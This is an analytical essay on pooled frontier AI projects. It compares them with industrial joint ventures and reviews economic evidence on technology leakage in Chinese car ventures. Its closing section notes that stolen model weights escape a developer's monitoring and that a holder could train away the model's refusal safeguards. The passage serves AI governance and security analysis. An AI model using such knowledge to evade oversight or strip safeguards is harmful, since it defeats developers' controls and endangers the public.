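# Whether lessons from industrial joint ventures transfer to a pooled frontier AI project

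## What would be pooled, and why joint ventures are taken as a guide

A joint venture is a separate business that two or more firms, called its parents, own and govern together while otherwise staying independent. Each parent contributes something the venture needs, such as money, a factory, a technology or a way into a market, and in return gets a share of the profits and usually some seats on the board. Competitors often form joint ventures. General Electric and Snecma, a French engine maker then owned by the state, set up CFM International in 1974 to build airliner engines, and both went on making other engines separately.

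Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed a comparable arrangement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. In a pooled project, several states, or firms from several states, would own and oversee one AI developer and combine their staff, money, computing power and models in it. No such project has yet trained a frontier model, so any prediction of how one would fare has to draw on other cases. Industrial joint ventures are an obvious choice, above all those between Western manufacturers and state-linked Chinese partners, because they provide the longest record of rivals sharing technology within a jointly owned company.

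That record bears on three worries: leakage, operational control and deadlock. Leakage occurs when one parent's technology passes to another parent, or to an outsider, beyond what the parents agreed. Operational control is the practical ability to run, change or stop the venture, and a parent with few shares or votes can hold it. Deadlock occurs when the parents cannot agree and no rule lets one of them decide.

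### Why firms form joint ventures

A firm whose technology another firm wants can sell it a licence to use the technology for a fee, which is simpler than forming a joint venture. Licences work well when the knowledge can be written down and the seller can check how the buyer uses it. Much manufacturing knowledge meets neither condition, because it lies in the habits of engineers and line managers. Buyers also need to see a secret to judge its worth, but they have less reason to pay once they have seen it.

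The other option is a merger. It puts the former rivals under one owner and one chain of command, so they no longer risk leaking information to a competitor or deadlocking with a partner. But each firm has to take on the whole of the other, competition authorities may object, and governments often refuse to let a foreigner buy a company they regard as strategic.

A joint venture lies between the two. The parent companies split the cost and the risk, and their staff work in the same building, where they can share knowledge that isn't written in any manual. The parents keep the rest of their businesses separate. The drawbacks are that the venture answers to two owners and that each parent trains a partner that may later compete with it.

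Many foreign firms in China had to form joint ventures. The government's 1994 automotive policy limited foreign owners to half of any company that assembled cars, and steep tariffs made importing a poor substitute. A foreign carmaker that wanted Chinese customers needed a Chinese partner, normally a state-owned one such as SAIC, which belongs to the city of Shanghai. Chinese officials openly described the policy as trading market access for technology.

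China lifted its 50% cap on foreign ownership of carmakers in stages: for electric cars in 2018, for commercial vehicles in 2020 and for the remaining passenger cars in 2022. Tesla used the first step to build a wholly owned factory in Shanghai, and BMW raised its share of its Chinese venture from 50% to 75% within weeks of the last. Both moves suggest that foreign firms often accepted equal ownership because they had to, though not always, since Volkswagen and SAIC agreed in 2024 to extend their venture to 2040. Some of what happened inside these ventures may therefore be due to the requirement to share ownership rather than to sharing itself.

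### Weights, compute and know-how

Partners in a pooled AI project would share different things from partners in a car factory, starting with the model itself. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the model vast amounts of text and other data, compares its predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. The developer can store the finished weights in a file, and anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training or knowing how the developer did it.

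Compute is computing power from AI chips, used to train models (training compute) and to run them (inference compute). According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. Another 10,000-fold increase, which Belfield thought possible by 2030, would need a data centre with tens of millions of chips and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The data centre would need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Compute is therefore the most physical of the assets, since it is housed in buildings on some state's territory and draws on that state's grid.

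AI compute is also very unevenly spread. The United States controls about 75% of the world's total, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). The paper also explains why pooling makes economic sense. Training is a large fixed cost, so partners who split it can each have a model that none of them could have afforded alone. Inference costs rise with the number of users in each country, so each country can pay its own.

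Know-how is knowledge of how to build the next model, including which data to use and in what mixture, which designs have already failed, and how to keep tens of thousands of chips working on a single job for months. Some of it is in people's heads, and some is in code and records. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite ample compute and data, partly because it didn't have enough leading researchers. They list data as a separate asset, but most training data is already public, and the expensive remainder, which experts have labelled by hand, is a set of records much like the rest of the know-how.

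### The main proposals

Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose the most ambitious design, which joins the two main rivals, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They start from the danger of an arms race, in which the state that is falling behind has a reason to attack before its rival's lead becomes permanent. They argue that disarmament will not work because giving up frontier AI also means giving up medicines and economic growth, whereas giving up missiles frees money for something useful. Sharing a finished model costs almost nothing, so the two powers could in principle promise to share, but neither could trust the promise because the other might secretly keep a better model.

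Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, with enough money from both governments to make the joint lab the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The lab's purpose is to pass technology between the two sides' researchers, and they write that between such rivals "leaks are a feature". Using the shared know-how in a secret national lab would still count as leakage. The design relies on the joint lab's talent and funding to keep it ahead of such efforts, and the essay proposes no inspections.

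A second design keeps China outside at the start. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that democratic states together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. They would hold at least a short monopoly on it, which would allow them to slow down at dangerous moments. The plan aims to keep any single country from ending up in control, but it gives the United States 52% of the equity, and therefore of the votes, because MacAskill doubts that it would join on lesser terms. Most of the safeguards are therefore meant to stop the United States, as the largest parent, from taking over the whole project. Leaders of all the founding states could shut down the data centres, and each founding state would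 hold one part of the encrypted weights. China could join later, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. MacAskill calls the proposal tentative and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

The earliest and strictest of these plans is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which would allow only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI and place a moratorium on large training runs everywhere else. Its rules for protecting know-how are unusually concrete. Scientists would work in separate compartments, on systems cut off from the internet. They would sign non-disclosure agreements enforced with prison sentences, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar work after they leave. The paper sets aside the question of whether states would accept the moratorium.

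Belfield outlines a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, grow as the pilot delivered results and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries come only in the last phase, so China would be at most a late counterpart, as in MacAskill's design. Abecassis and colleagues leave out both the United States and China. They address "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have AI talent and some compute but could not reach the frontier alone. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in such countries.

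| Proposal | Parents | Where the computing happens | Frontier AI outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib | US and China, through a merger of one leading lab from each | Inference compute split roughly equally between the two | No ban; the joint lab has to stay ahead |
| Forethought | US and eight other founding states; more states and firms may buy in | Half the data centres in the US, the rest across the founding states | Members stop their own; other states must stop too or lose AI-related trade |
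| Hausenloy and colleagues | All states that sign the treaty | One secure site, or a network of fewer than ten labs | Illegal above a compute threshold |
| Belfield | US, allied states and companies | Facilities with extensive security controls | Remaining projects join at a late stage |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized states without the US and China | Members' own data centres, as far as possible | Continues; the partnership competes with it |

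### A first real case in Europe

On 2 December 2026, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced the European Future AI Initiative, a pooled project initiated by Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland together with the European Commission. It is to be a non-profit, open-science research lab for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much compute for universities. The first stage should raise more than €1 billion. Private founding partners, including the German group Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating states plan to add 100 million GPU hours on public machines in each of those years (GPUs are the chips that train most AI models).

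These quantities are modest by frontier standards. A hundred million GPU hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, less than half the number in Jupiter, the German public supercomputer that Abecassis and colleagues cite. In 2025, Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run of 2027 alone would cost $2.8 billion. The Élysée text mentions going beyond large language models, which may be an acknowledgement that the lab cannot win by outspending American companies on the methods they already use.

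The initiative has chosen the legal form of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which lets EU member states run a shared digital project as one legal entity. Eight member states and the Commission have already used this form to pool resources for digital services in schools, according to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*. The new consortium still needs approval, which the Commission has promised to speed up. The lab should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

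The lab will be only a partial test of the joint-venture lessons. Its members are allies inside a common legal order, and because it publishes its results, it has little to fear from leaks of them. It can still run into trouble over who controls the machines and what happens when one of the seven governments wants something different from the rest.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, whose rivalry motivates most of the proposals, have no such project under way. Shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement on AI "may be near impossible". The US government was accusing China of extracting capabilities from American models, while China was accusing the United States of trying to build a monopoly.

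Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a plan for an AI dialogue in November. There was no major breakthrough, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) counts technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control,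 but does not mention military decisions.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls were still open when the leaders parted. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The two governments are thus at the stage of crisis communication, while the US is working to restrict China's access to the compute that a joint lab would have to share. A design like Goldstein and Salib's would first need a political reversal, and a much larger one than the allied designs need.

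### The argument from analogy

The case for learning from joint ventures has the form of an argument from analogy, and it is easier to examine in separate steps:

1. Joint ventures between rivals showed certain outcomes, among them leakage, disputes over control and deadlock.
2. Particular mechanisms caused those outcomes.
3. The same mechanisms would operate in a pooled AI project.
4. Similar outcomes are therefore likely in a pooled AI project.

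The first premise is on record, and economists have measured how much technology moved in the Chinese car ventures. The second is harder to establish. A Chinese carmaker that improved after taking a foreign partner may have learned from that partner, but it could also have hired engineers elsewhere, bought from better suppliers or matured as the market boomed. And because the government required the ventures, they may have gone worse than ventures between willing partners would have.

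Most of the disagreement about AI is over the third premise. A lesson from joint ventures applies to a pooled AI project only if the mechanism behind it also operates there. It is not an objection in itself that cars and software are different products, and the comparison gains no support from the fact that both arrangements have shareholders and a board.

The lesson from bargaining over market access applies to some pooled designs but not others. Foreign carmakers shared technology on terms they disliked because the Chinese government controlled access to a market they wanted to enter. Once that control loosened, Tesla and BMW chose other terms. This kind of bargain requires someone who can make access conditional. Goldstein and Salib's joint lab would largely lack this condition, since each superpower brings its own market and neither needs the other's permission to build AI. Belfield's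 partnership would meet it, because access to advanced chips is a key incentive to take part. So would MacAskill's consortium, where states that keep training their own frontier models lose AI-related trade. Smaller members of these two projects could find themselves in roughly the carmakers' position, conceding more than they would like in exchange for chips rather than customers.

### Are treaty bodies a better comparison?

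If the owners are states, a joint venture may be the wrong comparison. Most of the proposals use an international organisation as at least one of their models. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the fusion reactor project ITER. Belfield borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and MacAskill from Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments founded in 1964.

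The objection has force because firms are subject to courts in ways that states are not. The parents of a joint venture can specify in their contract which law applies and who will arbitrate disputes, and under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries will enforce the arbitrators' award against the losing party's assets. An international court can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction, and no higher authority can force a nuclear power to comply with the judgment.

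Shares in a commercial venture also have a market price, or at least one that an accountant can estimate. Many of the usual ways of ending a dispute between the parent companies depend on this. Under a buy-sell clause, for example, one parent names a price and the other must either buy or sell at it. This works because both can value the business and either would accept money for its share. A state's share in a project that may decide the military balance has no such price, because probably no sum would compensate a government for leaving its rival in sole possession.

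Ventures with state-linked Chinese partners already had part of this problem, however. The government that owned the Chinese partner also wrote the industry's rules, licensed the factory and appointed the local judges. For decades, Chinese law required the partner's consent and official approval before a foreign parent could sell its shares, and the ownership cap further limited who could buy them. Many of these ventures lasted for decades despite weak courts and a thin market for their shares. They are a better guide to a project among states than a venture between two American firms would be.

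The reply is only partly convincing. A foreign carmaker could still bring a claim before arbitrators in Stockholm or Singapore if its contract provided for that, ask its own government for help, or write off the investment and leave. A state that leaves a pooled AI project may have given up its security, and it has no higher government to ask for help.

Whether treaty bodies or joint ventures are the better comparison also depends on the question. Treaty bodies offer little evidence about leakage. CERN, for example, publishes its results, and its most valuable possession is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets that no member could remove. But the experience of treaty bodies is more relevant than any company's to withdrawal and deadlock among sovereign members. Some precedents combine features of both. Intelsat was a treaty organisation whose members held investment shares, and Airbus, which Abecassis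 and colleagues name beside CERN, began as a consortium of government-backed national aerospace firms. MacAskill's plan is a similar mixture. It would sell 23% of the equity in stages to later members, including companies, which would give the shares something like a price, but it reserves the votes for states.

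## How partners in industrial joint ventures acquired each other's knowledge

Joint ventures offer much better evidence about leakage than treaty bodies do. Economists have tracked thousands of ventures in Chinese industry, along with their Chinese parent companies and firms that had no stake in any venture, and can roughly estimate how much each group gained. The groups did gain, but less and more slowly than the political dispute over "forced technology transfer" might suggest, partly because of the kind of knowledge that a factory depends on.

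### Why factory knowledge moves slowly

Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't fully put it into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A drawing gives the exact shape of a car door and the force of the press that stamps it. If the doors come out slightly warped, an experienced operator may know what is wrong from the sound of the press, but a newcomer can't learn this from the drawing. Newcomers learn it by working next to experienced operators, usually for a long time.

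Moving this knowledge is expensive even when both sides are willing. In *Technology Transfer by Multinational Firms* (1977), the economist David Teece examined 26 projects in which companies moved a technology to a plant in another country. Engineers' time, training and losses from early production that went wrong made up 19% of a project's total cost on average, and 59% in the highest case. Firms that had moved the same technology before could do it more cheaply.

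Sharing a building doesn't guarantee learning. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) describes the first foreign car ventures in China, which mostly assembled kits of imported parts. The kits let foreign carmakers avoid a tariff of around 250%, but the Chinese partners learned little from them about designing a car or making its components. China's 1994 automotive policy therefore banned the kits and required ventures to use local parts and set up research centres.

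How much a partner learns also depends on its "absorptive capacity", which Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. On this view, research spending produces inventions and also keeps a firm able to understand other people's. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to recognise important advances, and may find it very expensive to return.

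Two partners with the same access to a venture can learn very different amounts. A rival slightly behind the leader should gain more than a beginner, which can't use most of what it sees. It should probably also gain more than an equal, which has little left to learn.

### How much Chinese carmakers learned

Bai and colleagues measured the knowledge that passed from car joint ventures to the models that the ventures' Chinese parent companies designed and sold under their own brands. They used surveys by the market research firm J.D. Power, which covered nearly all passenger models made in China from 2001 to 2014. Owners reported faults from the first 90 days of ownership in nine categories, such as engine or seats, and rated their satisfaction with ten aspects of the car, which gave 19 measures of quality for each model.

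The fault rate of domestic cars fell by more than 75% between 2001 and 2014. Domestic models had 65% more faults than the ventures' models in 2001 and 33% more in 2014. The Chinese parents of ventures improved fastest. Faults in their own models fell from 485 per 100 cars in 2001–2003 to 123 in 2014, while faults in the models of carmakers without a foreign partner fell from 348 to 133.

The ventures may not explain the difference, because the two groups were not alike. All the parents were state-owned, whereas the other group included private firms. The parents also had no brands of their own before their ventures began, so there is no earlier record to compare with.

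Bai and colleagues got around this by comparing patterns of strengths and weaknesses instead of overall quality. German ventures tended to make cars with good engines, for example, and Japanese ventures made cars that used little fuel. If knowledge passed from a venture to its Chinese parent, then the parent of a German venture should make cars whose engines are good relative to the rest of the car, and this should be less true of unconnected carmakers. The first step was to work out the relative strength of each model on each measure. In simplified form:

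relative strength = score − the model's own average that year − the average on that measure for cars of the same class that year

Subtracting each car model's average removes the effect of anything that makes a carmaker better or worse in every area, such as subsidies or good management. In the second step, the study paired every domestic model with every venture model on sale in the same year. Of nearly 14,000 pairs, 723 linked a Chinese parent's model with one from its own venture, and the study tested whether strengths matched more closely in those pairs than in the rest.

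Chinese parent companies acquired knowledge through their joint ventures. When a venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some measure (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average), the Chinese parent's models in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other domestic models did. For two models made by the same venture, the figure was 0.584, so the similarity between parent and venture was about 17% of the similarity within a venture.

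The paper's best-known number, 8.3%, is the share of the Chinese parents' quality improvement that Bai and colleagues attribute to ownership ties, not the size of the improvement itself. Over the whole period, the ventures' cars averaged 179 faults per 100 cars. The parents' own cars had 498 in 2001, which was 319 more. If the ownership tie closed 9.8% of that gap, it removed 31 faults per 100 cars, or 8.3% of the parents' total improvement of 375.

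The calculation assumes that overall quality spread at the same rate as particular strengths, which the data can't confirm. It also leaves out whatever the whole industry learned from having foreign carmakers in the country, since firms without a partner benefited from that too. The 8.3% is therefore an estimate of the extra gain from being a parent, and total learning from foreign firms was probably larger.

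### Was it really learning?

Two firms can make similar cars without either having learned from the other, so Bai and colleagues tested several other explanations. The effect probably doesn't come from partners picking each other because their strengths already matched, since it comes entirely from ventures formed before 2000. At that time most Chinese partners had hardly any experience of making passenger cars, so there were few strengths to match. In the cases whose history the paper traces, the central government chose the partners.

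Similarity was strongest when the parent's plant and the venture's were in the same province, which may partly reflect neighbouring factories learning from each other regardless of who owns them. But it remained substantial when the plants were in different provinces. The two were also not designing for the same customers. Ventures' cars cost much more, and in household surveys buyers were no more likely to consider a parent and its own venture together than an unrelated parent and venture.

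Brand reputation doesn't seem to explain why Chinese parents had similar strengths to their partners. If the parents had cultivated the strengths for which their partners' brands were famous, the best-known partnerships should show the greatest similarity. Consumer surveys found that awareness of the partnerships ranged from 7% for one venture to 74% for another, but greater awareness did not go with greater similarity. Technology purchases can't explain the similarity either. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licences in the Chinese car industry over nearly two decades, only 27 came from a joint venture.

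Together, these tests make a good case that learning took place, and they suggest that it took a long time. Bai and colleagues found no detectable effect in ventures up to ten years old and a clear one (0.131 standard deviations) in older ones. Most of the older ventures date from before 2000, so the difference could reflect when they were founded rather than how long they had operated. However, similarity also increased over time within the same partnership, which points to age. Part of the delay may be because many parents had for years no products of their own in which new skills could show. They were content to build cars through their ventures and launched their own brands only after the government began to promote domestic brands in 2004.

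Knowledge probably passed between partners through workers who changed jobs and through shared suppliers. Using the career histories of about 53,000 LinkedIn users, Bai and colleagues found that 27% of the workers who left a venture for a domestic carmaker went to the venture's own Chinese parent, compared with 9% if they had moved at random. They estimated that this greater movement of staff accounts for 34% of the extra learning. A venture's car model and a parent's car model had 12 suppliers in common on average, compared with 5.4 for unconnected pairs, and shared suppliers account for another 14% of the extra learning. About half remains unexplained. These estimates don't prove cause and effect, since firms that were already cooperating closely may also have exchanged more staff.

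The effect grew with the number of cars the venture had built, but not with the number the parent itself had built. This also fits the idea that parents learned by observation.

### Three routes out of the foreign parent

The car industry is unusual because the state required its joint ventures. *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) covers all of Chinese manufacturing from 1998 to 2007. It matches the official register of joint ventures with a survey of industrial firms and with patent records, giving a sample of about 17,900 Chinese parents and 116,000 other firms. It traces technology from the foreign parent to the venture, from the venture to its Chinese parent, and from the venture to firms with no stake in it.

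The first route, from the foreign parent to the joint venture, carried more knowledge than any other, as one would expect, because the parent wants its own venture to succeed. Before 2002, ventures were around 50% more productive than comparable Chinese firms in the same industry and region. The lead later shrank to about 30%. This comparison does not establish that forming a joint venture caused the lead, because there is no data on a venture from before it existed.

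For the second route, Jiang and colleagues compared how Chinese parent firms changed after entering a venture with how firms that never entered one changed. Comparing changes matters because foreign investors chose partners that were already larger, more productive and more inventive than average. In the years before a venture began, the future parent firms were improving no faster than other firms. Afterwards, their productivity rose by 7.3% and their patent applications by about 5%. Using a different statistical method, which allows ventures to have different effects at different times, the researchers estimated a productivity gain of 15%.

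*International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, compares the productivity advantages of the ventures and their Chinese parents. By one of its measures, the parents' advantage was about a sixth of the ventures' and grew by roughly 0.6% a year, less than half as fast.

Knowledge also spread, by a third route, to firms that had signed no agreement. When ventures' share of an industry's sales rose by ten percentage points, other Chinese firms in that industry became about 9% more productive before 2002. From 2002, after China had joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), the increase was about 15%. Companies that sold parts and materials to ventures also gained from then on, because they had to meet the ventures' standards. Spillovers within industries account for about 5% of the growth in Chinese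 firms' average productivity over the decade.

Spillovers grew just as China promised to protect foreign patents and stop demanding technology in return for market access. Jiang and colleagues suggest that foreign companies felt safer and so brought better technology. Much of what then spread did so legally, through suppliers, job changes and conversations at trade conferences. Stronger legal protection can therefore increase total leakage, because it encourages owners to expose more.

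These results also complicate the idea of absorptive capacity. In the earlier version, firms that spent heavily on research benefited most from spillovers, and ventures learned more from other ventures than purely Chinese firms did, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict. But in the latest version, the Chinese parents that gained most were small, young and private. Size is evidently a poor measure of the ability to learn. A small firm may also gain proportionally more from the same knowledge, because that knowledge affects a larger part of its business.

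### Would wholly owned factories have leaked less?

A foreign company might try to protect its technology by not having a partner, but it is unclear how well this works because the estimates have changed between versions of the research. In the earlier version, Jiang and colleagues judged spillovers from joint ventures to be perhaps twice as large as those from wholly foreign-owned investment, but their figure for the latter came from a study of the United States. A year later, in *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2019), they reported that the two were about equal, each accounting for around 10% of Chinese firms' productivity growth. In the latest version, they give no estimate for wholly owned factories but expect them to leak less technology than joint ventures.

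Conference slides by Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2019) give the most detailed comparison of the routes. The table shows what share of Chinese firms' gains over the period each route explains.

| Who gained | Productivity: from ventures | Productivity: from wholly foreign-owned firms | Patents: from ventures | Patents: from wholly foreign-owned firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the same industry | 5% | None | 11% | 7% |
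| Suppliers | 19% | 23% | 5% | 9% |

The two kinds of investment had almost the same total effect, at 24% and 23% for productivity and 16% each for patents. Wholly owned factories mainly benefited their suppliers, while ventures also benefited competitors. The slides attribute this difference to wholly owned factories taking more business from their Chinese rivals, which cancelled out the gains from what those rivals learned. The estimates have changed so much that the exact balance deserves little weight. It is safer to conclude that full ownership did not prevent leakage, although it did remove the Chinese parent as a channel.

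*The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examines the same process from the American side. According to a summary of this research, *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China* (2025), the Chinese parent companies grew faster and their patents came to resemble those of their American and other foreign partners. Chinese firms outside the ventures also advanced, while US firms in the affected industries shrank or innovated less.

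Choi and colleagues argue that American companies formed too many joint ventures because each weighed the risk to its own profits and ignored the harm to other American companies. In their model, restricting joint ventures from 1999 onwards would have raised US welfare and innovation. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning is also relevant to projects among states. A company may accept a loss of knowledge to its partners that its government would not, and a government that is itself a partner in the project has reason to count the loss to the whole country.

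### Did ventures weaken Chinese carmakers' own innovation?

Some scholars think that the Chinese car ventures did their Chinese parents more harm than good. Sabrina Howell's *Joint Ventures and Technology Adoption* (2018), the main academic statement of this view, calls the policy one "that backfired" in its subtitle. Howell examined how carmakers responded to stricter fuel-economy standards, which the government hoped would push them towards better technology. Chinese firms instead met the standards by making lighter, less powerful and cheaper cars, and those with foreign joint ventures did worse than those without. Howell's explanation is that a state-owned parent earning large profits from its half of a venture has little reason to develop cars that would compete with the venture's.

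*Industrial Policy Without Illusions*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), similarly denies that the car ventures enabled technology transfer. It counts them among the failures that came before China's success with electric vehicles. Later history gives this view some support. State-owned carmakers and their ventures dominated the industry until the mid-2010s, and private firms then overtook them in innovation, according to Pekingnology's *How Local China Built the EV Boom*.

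This finding and Bai and colleagues' can both be true, although they appear to conflict. If a comfortable income from the venture made a Chinese parent less ambitious about everything it built, all its quality scores would fall together. Bai and colleagues subtract each model's own average before they compare anything, so they can detect whether a parent picked up its partner's particular strengths but not whether it tried less hard overall. Any loss of ambition would still have to be subtracted from the 8.3% benefit.

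Jiang and colleagues' results also point in the same direction as Howell's when they are broken down by the government's stake in the Chinese parent rather than averaged. A parent with no government ownership gained about 10% in productivity from a venture, and the gain shrank by 2.3 percentage points for every ten percentage points of government ownership. If the decline is linear, the gain disappears at a stake of about 42% and becomes a loss of about 13% for a wholly state-owned firm, though the estimate of that loss is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Still, the Chinese parents in the car industry were large state-owned firms, the group for which the case for a benefit is weakest.

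The matching strengths and the movement of staff suggest that the ventures transferred some technology. Howell's point about motive is more persuasive than the claim that they transferred none. The Chinese parents had access to good technology and a growing ability to use it, but often lacked a strong reason to do so. Private carmakers without a foreign partner, by contrast, had to make their own cars succeed. When the industry turned to electric vehicles, some of what the parents had learned about petrol engines lost its value. A partner that did not depend on the venture's profits, or that wanted the technology for reasons other than profit, would have had more reason to learn quickly.

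### How learning ends a bargain

Leakage also affects the venture itself, because a parent that has learned enough may no longer need its partner. Andrew Inkpen and Paul Beamish explain how in *Knowledge, Bargaining Power, and the Instability of International Joint Ventures* (1997). A foreign company typically enters a venture because it has technology but doesn't know the country, while the local firm has contacts, staff and an understanding of customers. Each has bargaining power as long as its partner can't get the same contribution elsewhere. If the foreign parent learns how to operate in the country, it needs the local parent less and can demand new terms, buy out its partner or leave.

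In Inkpen and Beamish's account, the local partner is at risk, because the foreign parent may acquire its local knowledge and then discard it as a partner. The political debate about China has mostly been about the opposite danger, that the local partner learns the technology and discards the foreign one. Both partners can learn in the same venture, so its future depends partly on who learns faster. Inkpen and Beamish add that a venture can stay stable for a long time if the foreign parent never tries to acquire local knowledge, or if the people on both sides have built a strong relationship.

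Gary Hamel analysed nine alliances in detail for *Competition for Competence and Inter-Partner Learning within International Strategic Alliances* (1991) and found large differences in how much partners learned. These depended mostly on whether a company had set out to learn or only to save money, how open its partner was, and how receptive its own staff were. Western companies had often joined to avoid an investment, while their Japanese partners wanted to acquire a skill. The terms of the contract mattered less than what engineers and managers did every day. Nine cases can't establish how often partners compete to learn from each other, but they show that a company can fall behind in that competition without noticing.

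Hamel also warned against judging alliances by how long they last. An alliance may end early because both partners have learned what they wanted, or survive for decades because one has learned nothing and remains dependent on the other.

*The Dynamics of Learning Alliances* (Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, 1998) offers an explanation for why only some ventures turn into races to learn. It distinguishes common benefits, which the parents earn from the joint work, from private benefits, which one parent earns by applying what it has learned to the rest of its business. Suppose a venture costs each parent 6 a year and brings each 4 in common benefits. Both accept the loss of 2 while they are learning because they expect to profit elsewhere later. The parent that finishes learning first has no reason to keep paying, and if it leaves, the slower one loses its chance to finish. Each therefore has a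 reason to hurry and to slow the other down. If the common benefits were 10, both would want to stay even after they had learned everything.

The balance between a parent's private gains and those it shares with its partner depends largely on how much of its business lies inside the venture. A company with many outside uses for a skill has more to gain privately than one whose whole business in the field is the venture. Parents with different amounts of outside business may therefore behave very differently under the same contract. The theory was presented with reasoning and examples, but no statistical test.

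McKinsey consultants Joel Bleeke and David Ernst reported in *Is Your Strategic Alliance Really a Sale?* (1995) that alliances had a median life of about seven years and that nearly 80% of joint ventures ended with one partner selling out. Seung Ho Park and Michael Russo followed 204 electronics joint ventures for *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (1996) and found that those between direct competitors were more likely to fail. Partners learning from each other could explain both findings, but so could changes in strategy, quarrels over prices or a sale the parent companies had planned from the start.

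The Chinese car ventures don't fit a simple learning race, because the partners stayed together while the learning took place. Bai and colleagues found the clearest signs of learning in ventures more than ten years old. The ownership rules made it hard for foreign carmakers to leave without giving up the Chinese market, and both sides were making money, so the common benefits were high.

Investment in the wider economy looks more like what Inkpen and Beamish would predict. Ventures in which the partners held shares received 43% of foreign direct investment in China in 1997 and 19% in 2012, according to Jiang and colleagues, while the share of wholly foreign-owned firms rose from 36% to 77%. Foreign companies may have learned enough about China to manage alone. But during the same years the government was lifting the requirement to have a partner in many industries, and some investors had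 come to distrust their partners. Foreign companies also continued to invest in joint ventures. Including those based on a contract instead of shares, joint ventures received $28.4 billion in 1997 and $24.0 billion in 2012, so all of the growth in foreign investment was elsewhere.

### The lesson in testable form

The findings on leakage support a prediction about any venture between rivals whose technology lies mainly in skills and routines. A partner will come to share the other's particular strengths more than outsiders do, but far less than the other's own factories do. This will take years, and in the Chinese car industry it took about a decade to show. How much the partner gains will depend on its own engineers, whether it has products that can use the knowledge, and whether it has a reason to try.

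Each part of the prediction could fail for a different kind of asset. The delay occurs because people have to learn by working together, and the gain is partial because skills are hard to pass on whole. The learner's ability matters because factory knowledge is useless to someone who doesn't understand it. If a partner could take a whole asset in a day and use it without understanding how it was made, the car industry's percentages and decades would not help estimate the risk.

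## Copying model weights

A partner can copy model weights and use them with little need to learn how they were made. The damage from a copy therefore depends less on how fast a partner learns than on how quickly the copied model becomes outdated and what other resources its holder has.

### What a copy contains

In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research organisation, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work because they are the product of its investments in data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who obtains a copy gets that product at once and needs very little absorptive capacity to use it. Running a large model takes skilled engineers, but many organisations already employ them to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

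A copy also frees its holder from the developer's supervision. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures that the American developer Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, warns that a thief could avoid these controls by running stolen weights on other machines. The holder could probably also remove the model's own safeguards, such as its refusal to help with weapons, through a little further training.

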